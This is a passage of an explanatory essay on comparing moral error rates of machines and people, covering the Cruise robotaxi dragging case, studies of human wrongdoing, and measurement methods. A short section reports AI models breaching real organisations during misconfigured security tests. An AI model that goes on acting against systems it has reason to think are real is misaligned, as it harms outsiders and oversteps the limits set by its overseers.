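A more confusing accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A woman walked into a crossing against the signal and stopped in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

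The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data for Cruise (2024), which published a redacted version of the analysis with a law firm's investigation of Cruise's conduct. Exponent concluded that the taxi drove on because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the analysis, about the woman's location, the part of the taxi that hit her and the taxi's own position. Without these errors, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

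Sensor limits caused some of this. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis of the same reports, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) notes that the taxi's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Better interpretation of the lidar data could not have recovered what the lidar did not register.

But a wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the movement. The software mistook the resulting difference in wheel speeds for a vehicle fault and stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Most of the error was therefore in how the software interpreted its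 data, and a better camera would not have corrected it.

The software had also tracked this woman for more than 35 seconds before the accident, but it lost her when she was a few feet away, just after a car had hit her. Koopman describes the taxi as behaving as if it had forgotten she was there. Uber's software had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. In both cases, programming the software to assume that a person it had detected was still nearby might have helped more than adding another sensor.

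Whether the first impact was an error depends on what we expect of the agent. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would barely have avoided her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have reacted too late. For a person, the impact would have been bad luck. A computer can react faster, and Koopman objects that Exponent's analysis sometimes holds the taxi to a machine's standard and sometimes to a person's. He also points out that the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crossings. If the law is the standard, the taxi may have made a moral error before anybody was hurt.

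The taxi's decision to drive on afterwards is easier to judge. Exponent says that an attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have continued without investigating. The taxi's first error was factual, since it would presumably have stayed put if its software had located the woman. It probably made a value error as well. The software had braked for an unidentified obstacle that it treated as a possible person, yet the taxi moved off without waiting for remote staff who could have looked through its cameras. That gives a lot of weight to clearing the lane and very little to the chance that someone is under the car. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise, whose stranded taxis had blocked traffic, may have influenced the design.

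The Nissan driver committed the clearest human wrong. The driver braked only after hitting the woman and then fled, which better eyesight would not have prevented. The remote staff connected within five seconds, when the taxi was already moving, so they could hardly have prevented the dragging. But Koopman finds no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did.

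Cruise's managers then made errors too. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but in most of the meetings they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise showed journalists a version of the video that left out the dragging. The law firm found no proof that the representatives had intended to deceive regulators, though it did not interview the regulators. Cruise acknowledges in a statement that California suspended its driverless permits partly because of this failure to disclose. The omissions did not injure the woman further, but they kept information from the regulators responsible for protecting other pedestrians.

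### Breaches during misconfigured tests

A machine may also misunderstand what kind of situation it is in. On 30 July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. Such tests are supposed to keep a model's actions from affecting outsiders. If the models believed the organisations' systems were part of the exercise, they made a factual error caused by whoever misconfigured the tests. If they had good evidence that the systems were real and carried on, they made a value error as well.

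The misconfiguration makes the first explanation plausible but does not establish it, since a model given a misleading setup could still detect that something was wrong. The model might also have been unsure whether the target was real. A careful human tester who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was real would stop and ask. A model that continued at those odds would have its threshold for stopping set too high, like the night robot that left an uncertain shape unchecked. At least one human error contributed to the breaches, because the models did not configure their own tests.

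### How many errors, and whose?

The Tempe crash shows why it may be impossible to say what share of an accident was the machine's fault. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. Volvo's brakes would probably have done the same. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car started to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. Each of these changes alone might have been enough. If we gave each missing safeguard full responsibility for the death, the shares would add up to far more than 100 per cent, and there is no obvious way to scale them down.

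The Tempe crash would therefore be listed as a human error in a database that classifies accidents by the NTSB's probable cause, but as a machine error in one that classifies them by what was driving. Both entries would be accurate, and a comparison of people with machines could give different results depending on which database it used.

It is clearer to ask separately what each agent did wrong, given what it knew and could do. By that count, the car in Tempe made two errors, the operator one and the company several, while Dhahran involved a malfunction and perhaps one or two moral errors by officials. These counts are still uncertain. The officials' false assumption about running times and their vague message could count as one error or two. Investigators also search much harder for human mistakes after a death than after an ordinary shift. Uber's managers had neglected to check the camera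 recordings on many nights when nobody was hurt, and if each neglected check was an error, most of their errors appear in no accident report.

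## Studies of education, temperament and circumstance in human wrongdoing

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who study human wrongdoing can begin with a group of children, professors or soldiers and find out how many go on to do something wrong. But they usually count rough substitutes for moral errors, such as convictions, lies told for small sums, unanswered emails and kicks that soldiers admit to.

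### Childhood self-control

The best-known evidence on temperament comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed about a thousand people since their births in the early 1970s. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011) combined self-control ratings from parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves, and compared them with later court records. Children with less self-control were more likely to have a criminal conviction by their early thirties. This held across the whole range of self-control, not just among a few very impulsive children, and after allowing for intelligence and social class.

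A conviction at 25 cannot cause a low self-control rating at 5, but a chaotic home could cause both. Moffitt and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing British twins. The twin with less self-control at 5 tended to behave worse at 12 than the other. A shared home cannot explain that difference, although bad behaviour at 12 is very different from an adult conviction.

*The Link between Individual Personality Traits and Criminality*, a review, reports that low self-control is linked to delinquency and violence across many studies. It describes people with low self-control as impulsive, short-sighted, easily frustrated and less concerned about other people's feelings. Some of the correlation may arise because caring little about others' feelings overlaps with being disposed to wrong them.

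Convictions also don't cover most of the conduct that matters in a nursing home, where a nurse who ignores a rude resident's bell usually breaks no criminal law. They are rare, too. In *Childhood individual and family modifiable risk factors for criminal conviction*, researchers in Brazil interviewed 1,905 children twice, seven years apart. Only 81 (4.3 per cent) reported a conviction, though the other 1,824 had surely done some things wrong by the age of 18. The type of crime was on record for just 41 of the 81.

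### Cheating when nobody can check

Laboratory tests of dishonesty measure smaller wrongs. Typically, a person rolls a die in private and wins money by reporting a six. Researchers cannot tell whether a particular winner lied, but they can estimate how many did from the share who report a six. If everyone were honest, about 17 per cent would do so. If 40 per cent do, the estimate is that about 28 per cent of those who rolled another number lied, because 1/6 + (5/6 × 0.28) = 0.40.

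*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies of cheating to see which personality traits go with it. The main candidate was *honesty-humility*, a tendency to deal fairly with people even when one could exploit them and get away with it. People who scored higher on questionnaires measuring this trait cheated less, and the association was fairly strong by the standards of personality research.

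Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, confirmed the link between honesty-humility and cheating in 1,916 people, using two tasks with real money. They also tested the "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism). All four were associated with cheating, but almost entirely because of an unpleasant core they share. Some measures of agreeableness also predicted cheating, but added nothing to the prediction once honesty-humility was taken into account.

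Some people do seem to have a lasting tendency to lie for money more readily than others. The questionnaires rely on self-report, and a skilled liar may claim to be honest, but that would probably weaken the link between answers and behavior rather than create it. The small stakes are a bigger limitation, because someone who takes a few euros from a research budget may never steal from a patient.

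### What heritability means

It is tempting to conclude that if temperament is partly inborn, teaching can do little about it. Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 51 twin and adoption studies. Their best-fitting model divided the variation between people into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Additive genetic | 0.32 | Genes whose effects simply add up |
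| Non-additive genetic | 0.09 | Genes whose effects depend on one another |
| Shared environment | 0.16 | Surroundings that make siblings alike, such as a common home |
| Non-shared environment | 0.43 | Whatever makes siblings differ, such as separate friends, plus errors of measurement |

Researchers infer these shares from how closely relatives resemble each other. Identical twins share all their genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the additive genetic effects and a quarter of the non-additive ones. If the model is right, the correlation between identical twins who grow up together should be 0.32 + 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.57. For fraternal twins it should be 0.16 + 0.02 + 0.16, or about 0.34. Twins raised together supply only these two correlations, too few to estimate three unknown shares. Studies of adopted children help to separate the shares, because these children share genes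 with one family and a home with another.

*Heritability*, here 0.41, is the share of the variation between people in a particular population at a particular time that is due to genetic differences. It does not mean that genes caused 41 per cent of any one person's thefts, because an individual's behaviour cannot be divided into genetic and non-genetic percentages.

Heritability does not show how much anyone can change. If a training course halved the number of times each nurse in a nursing home lost her temper, the genetic and environmental parts of the variation would both shrink to a quarter. Heritability, the genetic share of the variation, would stay the same even though residents faced half as many outbursts. If all the nurses had grown up in equally good homes, heritability would rise, because less of the remaining variation would come from upbringing.

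Estimates of the genetic contribution to antisocial behavior are uncertain. Rhee and Waldman found weaker family influences when they compared adopted children with their parents than in twin studies or studies of adopted siblings. *The heritability of antisocial behavior*, which pooled 15 earlier studies, put the genetic share at about 50 per cent. A critical commentary, *Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, argues that environmental influences confound the twin and adoption studies so badly that they don't support a genetic conclusion. A common concern is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would make genes look more important than they are. Even a large correction to the estimates would be of little use to a care home trying to judge whether its training works.

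### Ethics professors

If studying ethics makes people behave better, ethics professors should behave better than other professors. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked them about eight topics, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and organs, replying to students and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also check what the professors did.

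Schwitzgebel and Rust reported that ethics professors held themselves and others to somewhat stricter norms. But *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), a summary of the results, says that they behaved significantly better on none of the issues. Their behaviour was not reliably more consistent with their own views either. It matched their opinions more closely than other respondents' behaviour did on voting, but less closely on charity.

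The emails give the clearest evidence, because the researchers sent them and counted the replies. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that ethicists answered 62 per cent and non-philosophers 58 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of their students' emails answered 64.3 per cent of the researchers' emails. Some of these may have looked like spam, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about any self-reported error rate.

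In a later review, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust noted that they had led every published quantitative study of the question. An independent team that included Philipp Schönegger of the University of St Andrews put similar questions to 417 German-speaking professors, according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). The results were much the same on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, as the ethicists held stricter views about meat and also reported eating less of it.

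These comparisons cannot show that studying ethics has no effect, because the professors chose their own subjects. People who are troubled by their own conduct might be drawn to ethics, and studying it might then bring their behavior up to average. This explanation seems a little too convenient, but only an experiment could rule it out.

### A class about meat

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. One group studied the ethics of eating meat and the other the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. The researchers then looked at what the students bought with their campus meal cards.

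Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports that meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of spending among students who had discussed eating it, with no sign of a rebound during two months of monitoring. That drop, about an eighth, is surprisingly large for one class. The study shows that a lesson can move conduct towards its conclusion, but not that the students became morally better, since people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong.

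Schwitzgebel had not expected ethics classes to change behaviour much. An earlier review by Schwitzgebel found only four usable studies of their effects on behaviour, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations. Together the studies suggested no overall effect, but they were too limited to settle the question.

The psychologist Nina Strohminger, quoted in Scientific American, hoped the effect was real but could not rule out an unknown confounding factor, and she thought another nudge might easily reverse it. It is also unclear which part of the class worked. Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had the largest effect, for example when a discussion leader mentioned being vegetarian. He ranked the video second and rational argument last, while his two co-authors gave argument more credit.

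In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read a philosophical argument for vegetarianism and join a 50-minute discussion. Half of them also watched footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, but this time students were not randomly assigned to the comparison group, which was not taught about meat ethics. Even the students who did not see the footage became more critical of factory farming, which suggests that reading and discussion are enough to change opinions.

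Changing people's opinions is much easier than changing their behaviour. The ethicists' stricter norms had no visible effect on most of their behaviour, and many of the students who came to think that factory-farmed meat was wrong presumably went on buying it. Those who did, like the nurse who stayed in her chair though she knew a woman had fallen, professed a principle they did not act on.

### Schooling and crime

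Most people study little moral philosophy, but ordinary schooling may still affect their conduct. Lochner reports in *Education and crime* that 75 per cent of state prison inmates in the United States in 1997 had no high school diploma. This alone does not prove that schooling prevents crime, since impatience may lead a boy both to leave school and to steal.

In *The Effect of Education on Crime*, Lochner and Moretti (2004) used changes in the law to separate the effect of schooling from that of character. American states raised their school-leaving ages at different times, so some boys had to stay at school longer than others for reasons unrelated to their characters. If men who grew up under the stricter laws commit fewer crimes, the extra schooling is probably the cause. Lochner and Moretti found that schooling significantly reduced both arrests and imprisonment.

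Lochner and Moretti concluded that schooling reduced crime itself and not merely the chance of punishment. Because educated men might simply be better at avoiding the police, they checked this with a national survey that asked young people about their own behaviour. They estimated that when a man finishes high school, the resulting reduction in crime saves society about 14–26 per cent of the private return, which is mainly his higher earnings.

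Schooling can reduce crime without improving anybody's values. Lochner and Moretti point out that it raises what a man can earn lawfully, so he has more to lose by crime. A man who stops stealing for that reason has changed his conduct but not necessarily his moral judgement, the reverse of what happened to the ethicists. The result is the same for his would-be victims, but his good behaviour depends on having a job worth keeping and may not extend to wrongs that carry no risk of prison.

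### The 2006 survey in Iraq

Researchers can study temperament, training and circumstance together in soldiers. In an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, a US Army team asked for the first time about their treatment of civilians. Arkin later used the results in his argument for robot soldiers.

Some of the attitudes were alarming. Human Rights First's *Statement on U.S. Military Mental Health Report* lists a selection:

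| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |

Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that about 10 per cent of the troops surveyed admitted to mistreating civilians, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. High levels of anger, a lot of combat experience and a positive screen for a mental health problem were each associated with soldiers being nearly twice as likely to have done so. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army's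 acting surgeon general said that troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated anybody, which is hard to reconcile with those admissions.

The published figures also disagree. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13 per cent of soldiers surveyed admitted to needless damage to property alone, and 6 per cent to hitting or kicking. These figures are compatible with the other account only if hardly any Marines admitted to anything, which seems unlikely given their answers about torture. The paper also reports that 44 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, while *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) puts the figure at a little more than half. Different ways of handling blank answers may explain the gaps. The evidence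 supports only a rough estimate that about a tenth admitted to such acts.

That tenth also does not describe the whole Army. Jelinek quotes officials as saying that they chose the units with the most exposure to combat. The soldiers also judged for themselves what was "necessary", so a man who thought that kicking down a door or kicking the owner was part of the job would have answered no.

### What predicted mistreatment

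Anger is partly a matter of temperament, but months of watching friends die would make most people angry, and a survey taken at one moment cannot easily separate the two causes. *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013) found that aggression predicted unethical conduct with a standardised coefficient of 0.30, and that particular combat experiences were also linked to such conduct. Other things being equal, a soldier whose aggression was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.30 standard deviations higher for misconduct. This is a moderate association, and most of the variation in misconduct is due to other causes.

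Warner and colleagues studied post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which newspapers and defence lawyers had sometimes blamed for crimes against civilians. In their sample, soldiers with symptoms of PTSD had about four times other soldiers' odds of having hit someone or damaged property needlessly, but the two groups' odds were the same after the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other factors. Men who had seen heavy fighting were more likely both to develop PTSD and to mistreat civilians, so the disorder itself was probably not the cause.

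Combat exposure remained a clear predictor. Each additional point on a 45-point scale multiplied the odds of mistreatment by about 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base averaged 19 points, and the others averaged 8. That 11-point difference multiplies the odds by roughly 2.1 (1.07^11). Only 28 soldiers in this analysis admitted to mistreatment, so the estimate is rough. Soldiers who spent more time outside the base also met more civilians. Nobody counted these meetings, so we cannot tell whether combat made soldiers more inclined to mistreat civilians or just gave them more opportunities.

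### A test of ethics training

When a second survey in 2007 gave much the same results, the American general commanding central Iraq ordered ethics training for all his troops. It took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each group watched short clips from war films and discussed them from a script. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers searching a village just after a fight, and leaders used it to talk about stress and excessive force.

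Warner and colleagues compared anonymous answers from one brigade before and after the training. The first sample of 397 soldiers had been in Iraq for three or four months. Three or four months after the training, the researchers picked 500 soldiers at random for the second sample, and 421 took part.

| Answer | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% | 0.004 |
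| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | <0.0001 |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.093 |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% | 0.0007 |
| Stopped a comrade from mistreating a civilian | 5.0% | 2.9% | 0.152 |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% | <0.0001 |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | 0.0006 |

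The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance by the usual cut-off of 0.05, although it is in the right direction. The largest gains were in what soldiers said they would do. Fewer reported actually stopping a comrade, but fewer had seen any mistreatment to stop. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen mistreatment and 20 had stopped some. Afterwards, 12 had seen mistreatment and 12 had stopped some, though these may not have been the same 12 soldiers.

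Every soldier in the division took the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Warner and colleagues reply that they had no reason to expect an improvement, because in the Army's wider surveys soldiers who had been in Iraq longer generally behaved worse. They add that the second sample had seen more combat.

That last point may weaken their case. The questions about combat covered the whole deployment, while those about misconduct covered only the previous three months or so. In the first sample, 50 per cent had come under attack or ambush after three or four months, compared with 51 per cent in the second sample after ten months or more. If the samples were comparable, hardly anyone in the brigade had come under attack for the first time during those extra months. The later period may have been much quieter, and less fighting would have reduced mistreatment even without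 the film clips.

The soldiers had also just heard from their own leaders which answers were right. Warner and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because the two surveys were equally anonymous. But people want to think well of themselves even when they answer anonymously, as the professors' emails show. The training may have improved behaviour, reports of behaviour, or both. It probably had some effect, since property damage fell by nearly two-thirds, but the true effect is probably smaller than the table suggests.

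### Hurry and other circumstances

Trivial circumstances can matter as well as extreme ones like combat. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger whom two religious men have passed by. On the way, each student came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Most of the students with plenty of time offered help, but only a small minority of those who had been told they were late did. Preparing to speak about the parable made no significant difference to whether students helped.

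All of these students had chosen a religious education and presumably knew the right thing to do. Some of those in a hurry may not have understood what they were seeing, which would make their failure a factual error. Others noticed the man but kept going because someone was waiting for them. That is a value error, or perhaps a conflict of duties, since they had promised to help the experimenter. A night nurse faces a similar conflict when three patients call at once.

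The Good Samaritan study had only about 40 participants, too few to give a precise estimate of the effect of hurry or to show that the parable had none. Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data left open whether the parable had an effect. Later work has supported some other famous experiments of this kind and undermined others. Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the early stages of Stanley Milgram's study, in which an experimenter tells people to give a stranger electric shocks, and found nearly as much obedience as Milgram had. The Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards became cruel, has lost most of its credibility since Thibault Le Texier (2019) showed from the archives that the organisers had coached the guards.

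*Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave consistently across situations with the same structure. Those who cheated once tended to cheat again. The 1,916 participants were presumably the same ones as in the later study of personality, so the two studies do not count as separate samples. Some philosophers and psychologists had concluded from the early experiments that stable moral character hardly exists, which now looks like an overstatement. Consistent differences between people are compatible with the seminary result, because hurry can make nearly everyone less helpful while the kinder students remain kinder than the rest.

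### How far the risk has come down

Training improves behaviour, but only partly. Even if it accounts for all of the improvement Warner and colleagues reported, one soldier in five still insulted civilians afterwards and one in twenty still damaged property unnecessarily. The students who discussed meat still spent 45 per cent of their money on it. Longer schooling has the best evidence for reducing serious wrongdoing across a population, but it takes years and may work mainly by giving people something to lose.

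Argument on its own seems to have the least effect. Warner and colleagues doubt that the choice of film clips mattered much, and credit leaders who talked openly with their soldiers about what they expected. Schwitzgebel offers a similar guess about the teaching assistants. Neither team tested its explanation, which would require giving some groups the same material without the respected person. If they are right, the same influence could encourage wrongdoing just as effectively when the person people look up to is a sergeant who laughs at a beating.

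Changing circumstances may be easier than changing people, but it has been tested much less. According to Harben, soldiers in the 2006 survey had been in Iraq for nine months on average, but only 5 per cent had taken a rest break there. The Army team recommended shorter deployments or longer gaps between them to protect the soldiers' mental health, but nobody measured whether rest would also have protected civilians. A nursing home could test the effect of circumstances on a smaller scale by adding a second nurse to a randomly chosen half of its night shifts and counting how many falls go unnoticed until morning.

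## How to measure error rates so that people and machines can be compared

An *error rate* is the number of moral errors an agent makes divided by the number of occasions on which it could have made one. If the nursing home added a second nurse to half its night shifts, it could compare error rates with one nurse and with two fairly easily, because the residents, the building and the kind of worker would be the same. Comparing nurses with robots is harder, and whoever does the counting has to decide which errors and which occasions to include. Some of these decisions can reverse the result.

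### Occasions and difficulty

Suppose a robot checks each of fifty bedrooms ten times a night and makes one error in every 1,000 checks. A nurse checks each room once a night and makes one error in every 250 checks. Per check, the robot's error rate is a quarter of the nurse's. Per night, the robot makes 0.5 errors on average and the nurse 0.2, so the robot's rate is two and a half times the nurse's. Residents care most about how soon help comes after a fall, which neither rate measures. If the robot misses a fall at one o'clock, it may notice it on its next round, while the nurse may not be back until breakfast. A better method would treat each fall as one occasion and count an error if nobody came within an hour.

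Road deaths raise a similar problem. The website Driverless Future criticises most writers on self-driving cars for using deaths per mile to measure human driving, since one crash can kill several people for reasons that have little to do with the driver. Its American figures are 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so counting deaths instead of fatal crashes makes human drivers look about 9 per cent worse. Crashes are a better measure of how often drivers go wrong, although deaths are more useful for measuring harm.

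The cases also have to be equally difficult. In the invented figures below, the home sends its robot mostly to residents who sleep soundly and its nurse mostly to residents who wander.

| Agent | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 18 errors in 900 (2%) | 20 errors in 100 (20%) | 38 errors in 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Nurse | 1 error in 100 (1%) | 90 errors in 900 (10%) | 91 errors in 1,000 (9.1%) |

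The nurse errs half as often as the robot in both kinds of case, yet her overall error rate is more than twice as high. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. One remedy is to apply each agent's error rates to the same mix of cases. If half the cases were hard, the robot would err in 11 per cent of all cases and the nurse in 5.5 per cent. Assigning residents to the robot or the nurse at random is safer, because staff may not know in advance which cases are hard.

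Machines often get the easier cases, and sometimes a person steps in when a case becomes difficult. Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that test cars almost always carry a trained operator like the one in Tempe. When the operator takes over, developers have to work out whether the car would have crashed on its own. Leaving these incidents out would give the car credit for the operator's reactions. The human benchmark also depends on which cases it includes. Kalra and Paddock's covers all motor vehicles, and the human record would look better without motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate.

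### Severity, omissions and undetected errors

A simple count of errors favoured the broken fall detector over the working one, so whoever counts the errors needs to weight each kind, preferably before seeing the results. Even a weighted total can hide who suffers from the errors. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) discusses COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS made the same number of mistakes about black and white defendants, but that its mistakes about white defendants were more often in their favour and those about black defendants were more often against them. Showing this difference requires separate error rates for each group and each kind of mistake.

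Error counts easily miss omissions because most records describe what somebody did. If only actions counted, a robot that did nothing all night would have a perfect record. Counting every omission would be absurd, though, because at any moment a nurse is failing to do countless helpful things. A care home could instead write the same list of duties for nurses and robots, such as answering a bell within five minutes, and each bell would then count as an opportunity for error. The list should also cover cases that the robot passes to a nurse. A robot that passed on every case would make very few errors but do very little work, so its error rate means little without the share of cases it handled itself.

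Some errors go undetected, probably more often when people make them, because a robot can record everything it does. Suppose the robot errs in 1 per cent of cases and its recordings reveal 90 per cent of those errors, while the nurse errs in 2 per cent and the home learns of only 30 per cent of hers. The observed rates are 0.9 per cent for the robot and 0.6 per cent for the nurse, so the nurse appears to err less often than the robot even though she errs twice as often.

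Road statistics undercount human drivers' crashes because many go unreported. According to Kalra and Paddock, Americans reported about 190 crashes for every 100 million miles they drove, but the estimated rate is 382 when unreported crashes are included. A company whose cars recorded every crash, however minor, and had 250 over that distance would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and much better by the second.

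Two reviewers could estimate how many errors remain hidden by searching the same records independently. If the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then the first reviewer found two-thirds of the errors the second found. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, there were about 60, and the two reviewers together missed about 10. This is probably an underestimate, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other. The home could also put a dummy on the carpet on some nights, without telling the night staff which ones. The managers would then know how many staged falls there were to find, though nurses who discovered the plan might look more carefully than usual.

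### The comparative Moral Turing Test

Somebody still has to judge whether an act was an error. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a way to judge machines and humans together, based on Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. In a moral version, the questioner would ask only about right and wrong. But this tests how well a machine talks about morality, and a machine that does this well could still behave badly.

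Their next version tested conduct instead of conversation. Judges would read descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with identifying details removed, and try to pick out the machine. Allen and his colleagues saw a flaw in this too, because a machine might be easy to recognise if it behaved better than people do. They therefore proposed the *comparative Moral Turing Test*, in which the judges say which agent acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges do not choose it as the less moral agent significantly more often than the person.

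Passing this test is very weak evidence that a machine is as moral as a person if the judges make only a few comparisons. If the two were equally moral, the judges would choose the machine as the less moral agent about half the time. In a test with ten pairs, they could choose it eight times and the machine would still pass, because equally moral agents would produce eight or more such choices about 5.5 per cent of the time, just over the usual 5 per cent cut-off.

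The test also produces a ranking, not an error rate. The judges must choose one agent even if both acted well or both acted badly. They could easily also say whether each act was wrong by the stated standard, and counting those answers would give an error rate for each agent.

Allen and his colleagues had their own doubts about the test. A machine with a good overall result might still do a few things far worse than anything a person did. They considered requiring that it not lose any single comparison, but this would not help if the people it was compared with behaved badly. They also suspected that we would expect more of machines than of one another. If so, a judge who knows which agent is the machine may call its act wrong and excuse the same act by a person.

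### Judging the same act by a person and a machine

Psychologists have tested this with *vignettes*, short stories in which they change only who acts. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. The stories were versions of the trolley problem in which either a human or a robot could divert a runaway vehicle so that it killed one person instead of four.

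The participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people thought the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it. People blamed a human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but they blamed a robot almost equally for either. They therefore found the robot's sacrifice more acceptable than a human's and its inaction harder to excuse, rather than simply disapproving of the robot more.

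César Hidalgo and colleagues studied a much wider range of situations in *How Humans Judge Machines*, using more than 80 scenarios on subjects such as car accidents, failed rescues, privacy and university admissions. Hidalgo reports in *Trusting machines versus humans* that more than 6,000 Americans took part. Half of them read only about human actions and the other half only about machines, so nobody could compare the two versions and try to be consistent.

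The participants rated each act for harm, intention and moral wrongness. In the statistical model Hidalgo describes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, the judged wrongness of a machine's act depended almost entirely on harm, while that of a person's act depended on harm multiplied by intention. If an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, the lack of intention greatly reduces the blame on a human operator but makes little difference to the blame on a machine. This fits the finding that people judged machines more harshly for accidents, especially those that caused physical harm. In an interview with City Journal, *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo said the difference could go the other way in scenarios about fairness. When a machine did something good, such as preventing a disaster, people tended to take it for granted.

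Later experiments have given mixed results. Some of them concern the trolley problem again:

- An early study of Japanese students by Takanori Komatsu found no difference between their judgments of humans and robots. However, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, later found parallel patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.
- In an experiment that PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes, participants thought a human's decision more moral than an AI's, and blamed the AI more, whichever choice it made.
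- Malle and colleagues published a large follow-up in 2025. They found that people had broadly similar norms for humans and robots, but still blamed robots more for refusing to sacrifice one person for several.

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support from an unconscious patient than when a human doctor did. It didn't matter whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. But the gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, or when the doctor gave a lethal injection or removed a respirator at the patient's request. Part of the gap arose because people thought the AI was less competent and harder to understand. That part may not be a double standard, since someone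 who doubts a doctor's diagnosis has a reason to object to withdrawing life support.
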